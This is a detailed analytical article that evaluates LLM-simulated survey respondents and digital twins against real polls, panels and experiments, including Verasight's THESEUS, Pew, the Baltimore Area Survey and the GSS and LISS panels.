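The most common answer real people gave on healthcare was "always", which no simulated respondent chose. Every simulated respondent said a degree was "somewhat important", compared with 43 percent of real people. Another 20 percent of the public thought a degree extremely important, 23 percent were neutral and 15 percent thought it unimportant. A quarter of real people said they unplugged from their devices every day and 16 percent said they never did, but no simulated respondent gave either answer.

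The model did even worse on questions that allowed several answers. Verasight offered 77 options across these questions, and the model never picked 24 of them for any simulated respondent. Four of those 24 were each chosen by more than 30 percent of real respondents, including one chosen by 40 percent. Morris and Leff left these questions out of their main analysis, so the 14.5-point average covers only the questions that were easier for the model.

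The "don't know" answers to the zoning question are probably missing for the same reason as the "always" answers. When a model has to give the most likely answer for each person, as GPT-4 Turbo did for European voters, an answer that isn't the most likely one for anybody never appears, even if the model could have estimated its share exactly.

Morris and Leff concluded instead that the model drifts towards even distributions. They fitted a line predicting the simulated share of each answer from its real share and got a slope of 0.82, where a perfect simulation would give 1.0. This doesn't establish that the simulated answers were too even, because the slope also depends on the correlation between the two sets of shares. It equals that correlation multiplied by the ratio of the simulated spread to the real spread. With a correlation of 0.63, the slope would be 0.82 even if the simulated shares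 were 1.3 times as spread out as the real ones. Answers are also as unevenly distributed as possible when 100 percent of respondents agree.

The model in the June 2026 report had to give a probability for every answer, so it could include some "don't knows", and the prompt specified roughly how common they should be. This corrects the share of "don't knows" only if the researcher already knows how many people have no opinion. The three questions most similar to the obscure examples in the prompt (statehood for Washington, D.C., the budget and a third party) were still among the five with the largest average errors.

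### Sixteen questions for THESEUS

For its June report, Verasight tried to make the method as accurate as possible, using census records, predicted attitudes and GPT-5.4. The average error was 6.6 points, far below the 14.5 points in January, but the questions were different and nearly all political. Morris and colleagues list the error on each question.

These errors aren't quite comparable across questions, because the average miss shrinks when a question offers more answers and each answer has a smaller share of the public. The last column shows the percentage of the public whom the simulation placed under the wrong answer, which is the average miss multiplied by the number of answers and divided by two. The questions are sorted by this percentage.

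| Question | Answers offered | Average miss (points) | Public misplaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Trump's job performance | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Iran operation: good or bad use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Changing elections to get more parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Pardons for January 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
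| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Statehood for Washington, D.C. | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Single-payer healthcare | 5 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Taxing corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Tax cuts against social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
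| How much people had heard about the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |

The average error was about six times as large on the Venezuela question as on Trump's approval. The Venezuela question also had ten times as large a share of the public placed under the wrong answer, almost a third.

THESEUS was most accurate on two questions that pollsters ask every week, Trump's approval and the race for Congress. Morris and colleagues concede that this limits the simulation's value, since anyone can look up the latest polls on those questions. Its error on these two was close to what chance alone would give a real poll of 1,000 people, but it averaged 7.2 points on the other 14.

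Verasight ran the surveys between May 2025 and March 2026, so whether they postdate the model's cutoff depends on the question. Morris and colleagues say the model had no information about the American strikes on Venezuela on January 3, 2026. Some of the earlier surveys may predate the cutoff, though few of them would have been in the training text in enough detail to matter.

Morris and colleagues also tried several upgrades that a vendor might propose:

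- GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, were about equally accurate, each better on some questions.
- Averaging GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two models lean the same way.
- Simulating ten times as many people, which barely changed the overall error, didn't help the party groups either. Their error stayed near 11 points.
- Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national picture in the news summary and stopped differing from one another.
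- Asking the model to research the question and estimate the national result, then shifting every simulated person part of the way towards that estimate, did help on recent events. But the result is then partly a forecast made without simulating anybody.

The test was also a little easier because the same 15,000 Verasight interviews supplied both the personas' attitudes and the real answers used for scoring. Verasight also weighted the simulated people to match the political make-up of that pool, although the model never received the answers. A customer would want to know about the population outside Verasight's panel. Verasight estimates that the interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 to collect, and they are enough for fifteen ordinary polls of 1,000 people.

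The report attributes 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to predicting attitudes and, by subtraction, the remaining 3.0 to the language model. But errors from successive stages can cancel or reinforce each other, so subtraction can't separate them. The 3.6 figure also comes from five background traits, such as party and past vote, rather than from the 16 questions. Better personas might therefore remove much more or much less than 3.6 points of the error.

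### Memory, inference or stereotype

A simulated poll could be accurate for three reasons. The model might have memorized the published result of a similar poll. It might infer what a particular combination of traits would lead someone to think. Or it might assign the person a standard set of opinions based on one label, usually their party.

The model can't have memorized answers to the Iran question, which probably refers to the war that began at the end of February 2026. That was later than events that Morris and colleagues say the model already had no information about. Yet the simulation did better on this question than on anything except voting and approval. A president's war divides people by party, and a model trained on text about Trump's earlier policies can predict who will call it a waste of money. How much somebody has heard about an airstrike has little to do with party. Morris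 and colleagues give a similar explanation for the questions the simulation predicted well, noting that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval.

Party doesn't fully explain how accurate the simulations were. They did badly on the two immigration questions in both the 2025 and the 2026 reports, though few subjects are more partisan than deportation. The 2026 question asked about deporting people regardless of whether they had committed other crimes or how long they had lived in the country. Many voters who support deportation in general may hesitate at that, and a simulation that relied on party alone would miss them.

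The clearest evidence that models rely on stereotypes comes from a group of political scientists who simulated answers to the Cooperative Election Study. They found that simulated people mostly held the stereotyped positions of their party on every issue examined. Accuracy dropped sharply for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. These cases test whether a model can do more than repeat stereotypes, because a typical Republican and a typical Black voter give opposite answers and the model has to infer what someone who is both would say.

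The same team changed only the order in which the prompt listed a person's traits, and the topline moved by more than ten points in some cases. A model that was simply repeating a published topline would not have been so sensitive to that order. Each error in Verasight's reports was measured with one wording and one order, so a shuffled prompt might have done noticeably better or worse.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier's method of asking for a whole group's percentages avoids stereotyping individuals, and it was usually more accurate than personas on the same survey. But that was a backtest, and a model can draw on remembered results more easily when asked for a group's percentages than when asked to play one nurse in Ohio. Running both methods on a survey released after the training cutoff would show how much of the advantage remains. Results on the Venezuela question suggest that some would,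 because asking for a national estimate helped most there and on other recent events, but in that test the model was also told to do research first.

### Pew's test

Verasight sells access to human respondents, so an independent check is useful. Pew Research Center is a nonprofit that does not sell polls to clients, but it also relies on human panelists and has an interest in their value.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) compares results from digital twins, built from profiles of survey respondents, with high-quality polls of the public. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion overall, and especially poor ones for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

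Pew has published its questionnaires and results for decades, so some of the older material may well be in any model's training text. That would have made the simulations look more accurate than they are. A good result could therefore have reflected memorized answers, but a poor result is informative even if some of the surveys came out before the training cutoff.

The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's first report had found the same kind of exaggeration in Black adults' disapproval of Trump.

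### Why group differences come out too large or too small

Verasight's June report found the opposite error, with simulated Democrats and Republicans both less partisan than real ones and so too close to an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole public. In real polls, the parties are among the groups with more reliable results, because each includes many people.

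Differences in whether the model has to pick an answer and in how the researchers build the personas could explain why one simulation exaggerates the gaps between groups and another understates them.

Predicting the most likely answer for each person can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others, even when the model has perfect information about each group. If 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another agree with a statement, the model will predict that nobody in the first group agrees and everybody in the second does, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real figures are 60 and 80 percent, it will predict that everyone in both groups agrees, and the 20-point gap will disappear.

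Both happened in the December 2025 survey, where GPT-5.2 had to pick. On the value of a degree, all the groups gave the same answer and every difference vanished. On healthcare, this was the result by household income:

| Household income | Real people who said care was "always" or "usually" easy to get (%) | Simulated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73 | 0 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 77 | 35 |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 85 | 88 |
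| Over $150,000 | 84 | 96 |

The model correctly predicted that richer people find care easier to get, but it put the gap between the poorest and richest groups at 96 points when the real gap was 11. The largest real difference was by age. Among people over 65, 67 percent said care was always easy to get, compared with 27 percent of those under 30. The simulation could not reproduce this difference because no simulated respondent of any age answered "always".

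THESEUS used probabilities, which don't have this effect. When the model has little information, probabilities instead pull the estimates for groups towards the average, as probably happened in the Senate simulation.

Probabilities alone don't explain why the flattening was greatest for the parties. Morris and colleagues call it a paradox that the same problem didn't occur for Black voters, young people and college graduates, who mostly lean towards the Democrats. The way they built the personas may explain this. They predicted each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate statistical models that used only demographic and geographic facts. If nothing else linked those predictions, a simulated person's vote didn't depend on their party.

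Among 100 people with the same demographic profile, 50 might be Republicans and 50 might have voted for Trump, including perhaps 46 of the Republicans. If a computer draws each person's party and vote separately, only about 25 of the Republicans will be Trump voters. The other 25 will have voted for Harris or nobody, and a language model told to answer as one of them will reasonably give answers near the middle. The whole sample still has the right number of Trump voters, so the overall result can be accurate while the results for both parties are badly wrong. Black voters and young people keep their real lean because the statistical models did use race and age. The example persona in Verasight's appendix is a very liberal independent who didn't vote in 2024. Such people exist, but separate draws would also often produce that kind of combination.

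This is an inference from the description of the method. Verasight's existing reports can't show whether it is correct, because between January and June Verasight changed the model, the source of the personas and the form of the answers together. It could test the inference quickly by giving the same model the linked answers of real people.

If this account is right, it may also explain why Pew and Verasight disagree about which party is harder to simulate. Making every party look unanimous causes the largest errors for the more divided party, while pulling every party towards the middle causes the largest errors for the more united one. In 2026 the Democrats were probably more united than the Republicans on questions about Trump. That fits both Pew's simulations, which exaggerated differences and were especially inaccurate for Republicans, and Verasight's, which flattened differences and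 had their largest errors among Democrats.

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven subjects from crime to education. The models understated differences between groups on some subjects and overstated them on others. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and sometimes two models distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. They tended to erase group differences in reported access to services, whereas GPT-5.2 exaggerated differences between income groups on Verasight's healthcare question, so the direction of the error can vary even within one subject.

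Ratto also used a simple baseline that gives every group the average answer of the whole survey. It was more accurate than the models' answers for each group, even though having any of those survey results in their training text should only have helped the models. In the healthcare example, the real average of 78 percent would have missed the four income groups by about 5 points on average, while the simulation missed them by about 33.

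The baseline needs a real survey to supply the average. But a researcher who has that average and can't afford a larger sample would usually do better to report no group differences than to take them from these models. The errors were largest for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. On Verasight's healthcare question, the simulation was 12 points off for the richest households and 73 points off for the poorest.

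## Predictions fixed before the data: the Baltimore Area Survey and unpublished experiments

Most of the tests so far measured whether a simulation could produce the right percentages, and most of the simulations couldn't. People who design surveys and experiments often need something easier. A survey designer who has to cut twenty questions to ten wants to know which ones everybody will answer the same way, and a researcher with six versions of a health message wants to know which two are worth testing. Simulated respondents have done best at tasks like these, and the evidence includes a prospective test with several questions nobody had asked before.

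### Twenty-two questions in Baltimore

The Baltimore Area Survey interviews a new sample of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County every year. In early July 2026, that year's questionnaire was final, but nobody had answered it. This allowed Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, to run the prospective test described in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* On July 8 they registered GPT-4.1's predictions in advance, filing a fixed copy along with the prompt, the analysis and the scores that would count as success.

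The researchers made a simulated respondent, or digital twin, of each of the 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey. The prompt contained that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions from 2025, followed by the new questions. The 2026 survey used a separate sample, so the test could score predictions only for the whole population and its larger groups, not for individuals.

The main test covered 22 questions on subjects such as local shops, walking, open windows, plans to move, fear of deportation and trust in Johns Hopkins. For each question, the researchers registered three kinds of prediction. The first was the mean answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where the options of a five-point question count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The second was the variance, which measures how much answers differ. The third was the gap between two groups, such as city and county residents,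 in standard deviations.

For example, the simulation predicted a mean of 0.55 for satisfaction with local businesses, between "somewhat" and "very satisfied". It also predicted that city residents would score 0.65 standard deviations below county residents. When 1,161 real people answered, the mean was 0.55 and city residents scored 0.48 standard deviations lower.

### How a rank correlation works

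Bafna and colleagues judged the simulation mainly by whether it put the questions in the right order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the difference between a question's rank in the prediction and its rank in the real data. Five of the 22 questions illustrate the calculation. On the travel questions, 0 means the most frequent travel and 1 means never.

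| Question | Predicted mean | Real mean | Predicted rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people use their own vehicle | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| How often people walk | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |
| Satisfaction with local businesses | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 |
| Trust in Johns Hopkins University | 0.56 | 0.62 | 4 | 3 |
| How often people use public transit | 0.90 | 0.87 | 5 | 5 |

The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. That is a good score, even though the simulation was badly wrong about walking, predicting that the average resident walked a few times a week when the real answer was a few times a month. An error lowers a rank correlation only if it changes the order of the questions.

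### The scores

The table gives the rank correlation for each quantity across the 22 questions (21 for the group gaps, because every simulated respondent said they never cycled). It also includes two baselines and a measure of how well one random half of the real respondents predicts the other half.

| Quantity | Simulation | One half of real sample against the other | Most similar 2025 question | Average of 2025 questions on same topic |
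|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| City against county | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Black against white | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Full-time workers against unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Conservative against liberal | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

Four of the six predictions passed the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The two that failed were the predictions of variance and of the gap between conservatives and liberals.

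The simulation ranked the mean answers far better than either baseline, but the baselines were weak. One of them reused the result of the 2025 question with the most similar wording. Because it matched on words alone, it paired a question about how often people walk with one about how often they attend religious services, and a question about where they would like to live in three years with one about their gender. The study also did not compare the simulation with human guesses. A survey designer who lives in Baltimore could have predicted that few residents cycle and that most rarely take the bus, but it is unknown how well they would have ranked the other answers.

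To measure the noise in the real data, Bafna and colleagues split the 2026 respondents at random 1,000 times and correlated one half's ranking with the other's. They treat this correlation as the upper limit for any prediction. In the comparison of city and county, the simulation predicted half of the sample almost as well as the other half did, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.88.

But a perfect prediction could score above this "ceiling", because it would contain no sampling noise of its own. By the formula in the study's appendix, it would score about 0.97 on city against county, 0.84 on employment and 0.72 on ideology. So the simulation's 0.57 on employment is as good as a second small survey would manage, but could still be improved. The real figures for the employment gap are uncertain, because only 51 unemployed people took part.

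The score of 0.08 for ideology is hard to interpret. It is surprising because ideology and party gave simulations most of their accuracy in American elections. But real conservatives and liberals in Baltimore differed by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations on these everyday questions, so there was little difference for the simulation to predict. The method had also failed on ideology in a trial run on the 2024 survey, where it predicted the direction of the gap correctly on only 12 of 32 questions.

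These scores correct a coding error that had thrown out valid simulated answers to four questions. With the predictions as registered, the score for mean answers was 0.62 instead of 0.71. The employment score was lower, at 0.43, and missed its threshold, while the ideology score was higher, at 0.36. The correction is legitimate because it used the stored answers and no data from 2026. But recounting four questions moved the ideology score from 0.36 to 0.08, so 21 questions are too few to measure it. The 95 percent interval for the mean answers is also wide, from 0.34 to 0.90.

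### Direction without size

The scores for group gaps overstate how well the simulation predicted them. A gap is positive when the first group gives higher-numbered answers. A simulation that gets most of the signs right will rank the positive gaps above the negative ones and score well, even if it does not predict which gaps are large. This simulation got the sign right on 86 percent of questions for both the city-county and Black-white gaps.

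A survey designer studying inequality needs to know which questions divide two groups most, in either direction. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the gaps by size regardless of direction, the score for city against county fell from 0.88 to 0.48. The score for race fell from 0.68 to −0.05 and the score for employment from 0.57 to 0.07, both about as good as chance. Bafna and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the simulation anticipated which questions distinguished Black from white residents. The two questions with the largest real gaps between those groups were whether people had opened their windows and how wide, and the simulation predicted almost no gap on either. It predicted one of its larger racial gaps on worry about affording to stay in the neighborhood, at 0.62 standard deviations, but the real gap was 0.08.

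The simulated gaps were also too big. Across the 21 questions, the gap between full-time workers and unemployed people averaged 0.72 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.32 in reality. Part of the excess comes from variance compression, because the same gap equals more standard deviations when answers vary less. Ratto's three models also rarely identified which groups differed most.

### Questions nobody had asked before

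None of the 22 questions was supposed to be in the 2025 survey, but ten had appeared in 2024. One of those ten, on whether any windows had been open in the past day, turned out to be in the 2025 survey too, and every simulated respondent repeated the 2025 answer. Three more questions had appeared earlier with different answer options, and nine were new. The researchers had also picked GPT-4.1 because it did better than six other models on questions from the 2024 survey. One could therefore suspect that the old questions raised the score.

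Instead, when Bafna and colleagues dropped the ten questions from 2024, the score for mean answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The score for city versus county rose to 0.92 and for employment to 0.75, while the score for race fell to 0.58 and no longer met the threshold. The sizes of the errors show this more clearly. The last column below shows the error from guessing the middle of the scale, 0.5, for every question.

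| Questions | Number | Simulation's average miss (0–1 scale) | Average miss of guessing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked before | 9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Asked before with different options | 3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Asked in 2024 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| All | 22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On a five-point question, a miss of 0.05 is a fifth of one step, so the simulation was close on the new questions, which the model could not have memorized. It was hardly better than a constant guess on the questions that had been around for years. This difference probably has more to do with the questions' subjects than with their novelty. The older questions were largely about people's own habits and plans, such as how often they walk and where they would move, while many of the new ones asked for opinions about local businesses. For the older questions, the 2024 answers were also a much better forecast than the simulation.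 Among 44 questions that appeared in both 2025 and 2026, the rankings of the means in the two years correlated at 0.98.

The nine new questions still gave the best result for simulated respondents on unseen questions, in sharp contrast to Verasight's zoning question. But the Baltimore prompts contained 258 earlier answers per person, many of them about the same neighborhoods. Few clients who want to replace a survey will have that much information.

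### The percentages were still wrong

A simulation can get the mean answer right but the distribution of answers wrong. Bafna and colleagues tested whether the simulated and real answers to each question came from the same distribution, and rejected this for 20 of the 22 questions. With more than a thousand respondents in each group, such a test also detects small differences, but many of these were large.

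| Answer | Simulated (%) | Real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks a few times a week | 85 | 16 |
| Would prefer to stay in current home | 75 | 30 |
| Knows nothing about the Homeland neighborhood | 4 | 56 |

The first two rows show the familiar pattern of answers clustering on one option when a model has to pick. On average, the variance of simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real ones. The simulation also failed to predict which questions would produce varied answers. It placed walking among the questions with the least variation, but walking was among those with the most. Fine-tuning the model on earlier answers improved the variance ranking to about 0.44, no better than the crude baseline that matched questions by their wording.

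The error in the third row is different because simulated residents were familiar with nearly every neighborhood in the city, just as simulated respondents in Pew's test answered factual questions too well. Across 11 neighborhoods, the simulation's ranking of which ones people knew nothing about correlated with the real ranking at −0.36, compared with 0.90 for its ranking of which ones people would seriously consider living in. A language model can write a paragraph on every neighborhood in Baltimore, so it is poorly suited to estimating how many residents have never heard of one.

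### Predicting what an experiment will find

Predicting the result of an experiment is less demanding than predicting a poll. Researchers randomly show some people a message, show others nothing or something else, and compare their answers. The difference between the two groups' answers is the treatment effect. A simulation can copy this procedure by showing the message to half of its personas.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared effects predicted by OpenAI's GPT-4 with the real effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. The experiments had 119,330 participants and produced 469 effects. GPT-4 answered as each described person would, and the effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results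 of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), which counted 476 effects in the same number of experiments, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means that the predicted effects rise exactly in line with the real ones.

Some of the experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training text ended, so the model could not have read their results. For these, the earlier version reports a correlation of 0.90, higher than for the whole set. That result removes the most obvious objection to the study, that GPT-4 was recalling published findings, because its score should then have dropped on the unpublished ones. The test was not strictly prospective, since the experiments were finished and the researchers had the results before the simulations ran. But its sample of effects is twenty times as large as Baltimore's set of questions.

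Unlike the Baltimore study, this one also compared the model with human forecasters, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as their pooled forecasts of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants, whereas Pew found that simulated Republicans were especially inaccurate. This suggests that a model can be wrong about a group's opinions and still correctly predict which way a message will shift them.

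Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* They asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. Forecasts from GPT-3.5, the previous model, correlated at 0.07, so the choice of model mattered here as it did in Makerfield.

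GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to Bickley, its predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. *Can AI replace human subjects?* had a similar result when it repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Only 19 percent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. GPT-4 often got the sizes wrong even though it may have read about many of these experiments in training, since they came from leading journals.

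Variance compression probably contributes to this exaggeration. A message that persuades only a few real people may shift a whole group of near-identical simulated people in the same direction.

### Why the order can be right when the shares are wrong

The main reason is that researchers measure an effect by subtracting one group's result from the other's, which removes most of any lean the two groups share. Suppose 40 percent of real people support a policy, and 43 percent do after reading an argument for it. A simulation with a left-wing lean might give 55 percent without the argument and 61 percent with it. Both shares are at least 15 points too high. The simulated effect is 6 points instead of 3, which is twice the real size but in the right direction. A simulation that doubled every effect this way would still rank them perfectly. A topline is a single share, so the whole lean stays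 in it.

Subtracting one group's simulated result from another's cancels a bias that the groups share, but not an error specific to one group. In Baltimore, the simulation probably made the same errors for city and county residents on most questions, and it got the direction of the gap between them right on 86 percent of the questions.

The other reason is that the items being ranked are often far apart. The real means in Baltimore ran from 0.09 to 0.95, so an average miss of 0.11 left most of the order intact. In a close Senate race, the candidates may be 2 points apart, and a typical miss is several times that. Ranking is also less accurate when the items are similar. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations across those 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert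 forecasts. Choosing the best of ten similar messages is probably harder than telling a strong message in one study from a weak one in another, and it is closer to what a campaign would pay for.

### What a ranking is good for

Simulations are useful for deciding what to test on real people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticize the common practice of checking a simulation against people in one setting and then treating it as interchangeable with them in another. They discuss an alternative in which researchers use simulations to choose a study design, then take evidence only from human participants.

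The Baltimore data allow a rough check of how that would have worked for a questionnaire. Designers often want to drop questions on which almost everyone gives the same extreme answer. If they had flagged every question with a predicted mean below 0.2 or above 0.8, they would have flagged five, all of which turned out to be that extreme in the real survey. They would have missed only one, on whether local businesses meet families' needs, which had a predicted mean of 0.22 and a real one of 0.18. The predictions would have cost far less than a pilot survey.

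But one of the five flagged questions was about fear of deportation. The simulation predicted a mean of 0.02, which would mean almost nobody in Baltimore was afraid. The real mean was 0.16, and the answers varied far more than predicted. A designer who cut the question because of the simulation would have lost evidence that a minority of residents were afraid. Bafna and colleagues also caution that they haven't tested whether designers would choose better questions with the rankings than without them.

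Experimenters can use simulations in a similar way, to pick which messages to test or which published findings most need repeating. They shouldn't use the predicted effect to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the real effect is half the predicted one, the experiment needs four times as many participants.

The ability to rank messages also helps people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to rank existing ones.

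## Digital twins of survey panel members

The Baltimore survey interviews a new sample every year, so nobody could go back to the same people to check whether simulated residents answered as the real ones would have. Simulations must predict individuals' answers accurately, as well as the totals, to show which people hold an opinion or which opinions go together.

A survey panel is a group of people who have agreed to answer surveys repeatedly, so researchers can build a digital twin from a member's old answers and compare the twin's answers with that person's new ones.

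### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, took a personality test and played several games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each person's whole transcript and answered the same questions as that person.

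The twins matched 69 percent of participants' GSS answers, and participants matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves.

The division is reasonable, since no forecast can be expected to match every answer if people change one in five within two weeks. But it makes weak forecasts look strong, because even a forecast that ignores differences between people scores well above zero. In a later revision of the study, Park and colleagues reported that a forecast giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 59.3 percent of the time, which the division raises to 75 percent.

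The revision used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 GSS questions that resembled something in the interview. The last column below places each method on a scale from guessing the most common answer (0) to matching people's own consistency (100).

| Forecast of a person's GSS answers | Correct (%) | Divided by people's own consistency (%) | Share of the possible gain (%) |
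|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3 | 87 | 50 |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6 | 91 | 66 |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Language model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2 | 95 | 79 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

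Demographic personas, which most simulated polls use, were one point better than assuming everybody gives the most common answer. Detailed information about the person helped much more. The best twin did as well as boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that has to learn from real answers to the same questions. The twin had no such answers in its prompt, so this is the strongest result for digital twins so far.

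A perfect twin could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, so their own consistency isn't quite the upper limit on accuracy. If someone would answer "yes" nine times out of ten, two of their answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecast of "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time. The last two columns therefore slightly overstate the performance of every method in the table.

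### Why the questions were old

Park and colleagues didn't give the twins the participants' GSS answers, but they couldn't keep published GSS results out of the model's training data. They chose the GSS because social scientists treat it as a standard benchmark, since its core questions are repeated in survey after survey. Researchers have published half a century of its results, broken down by age, race, religion and party. The model can't have been trained on the participants' own answers, which Stanford University holds, but it may well have been trained on text describing how churchgoing Texans, for example, usually answer. The test therefore measures how well personal details place someone among known patterns of opinion. It can't show how a twin would do on a question nobody had asked before.

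The interviews also contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

Twins seem to predict much better when the known answers are close to the new question. In the original study, GPT-4o twins built from survey answers were only 76 percent as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, well behind the interview twins. The researchers had removed every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the revision they removed only the questions being asked, and the survey twins matched the interview twins at 87 percent. The model also changed, so this is not clean evidence that the related answers caused the improvement.

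The twins had no such neighbor in the money games, where participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The five kinds of twin were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as guessing the average choice for everyone (0.28). Even the two-hour interview did not improve the predictions. People's own second choices differed from their first by only 0.21, so their choices were partly predictable.

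Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that simulates human behavior, after collecting the data and before revising the study.

### Old answers and new questions in the Netherlands

The LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households, allows a test over a longer period. Its members answer the same core questions on family, health, work, religion and politics in successive waves, as well as one-off surveys on particular topics. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins from members' answers from before 2023 and compared them with the same members' later answers. One test used one-off answers to predict the core questions of 2023, and the other used core answers to predict the one-off surveys of 2023 and 2024. Each test had 500 people, chosen within demographic groups for having answered the most questions.

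The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same four prompt designs. The simplest prompt contained 34 background facts about a person, such as age, income bracket and household type. The second added a profile of up to 1,500 words that GPT-5.4 had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two included the facts, the profile and the past answers most relevant to each batch of questions. One design found those answers by matching words and the other by matching meaning. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also answered every question 500 times with no information about any person.

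| Information in the prompt | Core questions matched (%) | One-off questions matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (GPT-5.4 only) | 47.8 | 44.5 |
| Background facts | 48.6–51.5 | 43.0–45.8 |
| Background facts and written profile | 49.7–52.8 | 44.2–46.7 |
| Background facts, profile and related past answers | 51.0–53.6 | 44.2–46.2 |

(The ranges cover the three models.)

On the core questions, GPT-5.4 got about three more matches in a hundred with background facts than with no information, and years of survey answers added only about two more. On the one-off questions, which are closer to what a client would pay to have simulated, the added information gained GPT-5.4 at most one match in a hundred, and Claude Haiku did slightly worse with a person's full history than GPT-5.4 did with no information. The three models differed on exact matches by about as much as the simplest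 and richest designs did, although Jia and colleagues call the choice of model secondary.

The study has no baseline that uses other people's answers. Jia and colleagues argue that such a baseline would need the very answers the twins are supposed to replace. That is true for the one-off surveys, but the panel had already answered the core questions in earlier waves. The most common answer from the previous wave might have matched more than 53.6 percent of the answers, and each person's own previous answer would have been an even harder test.

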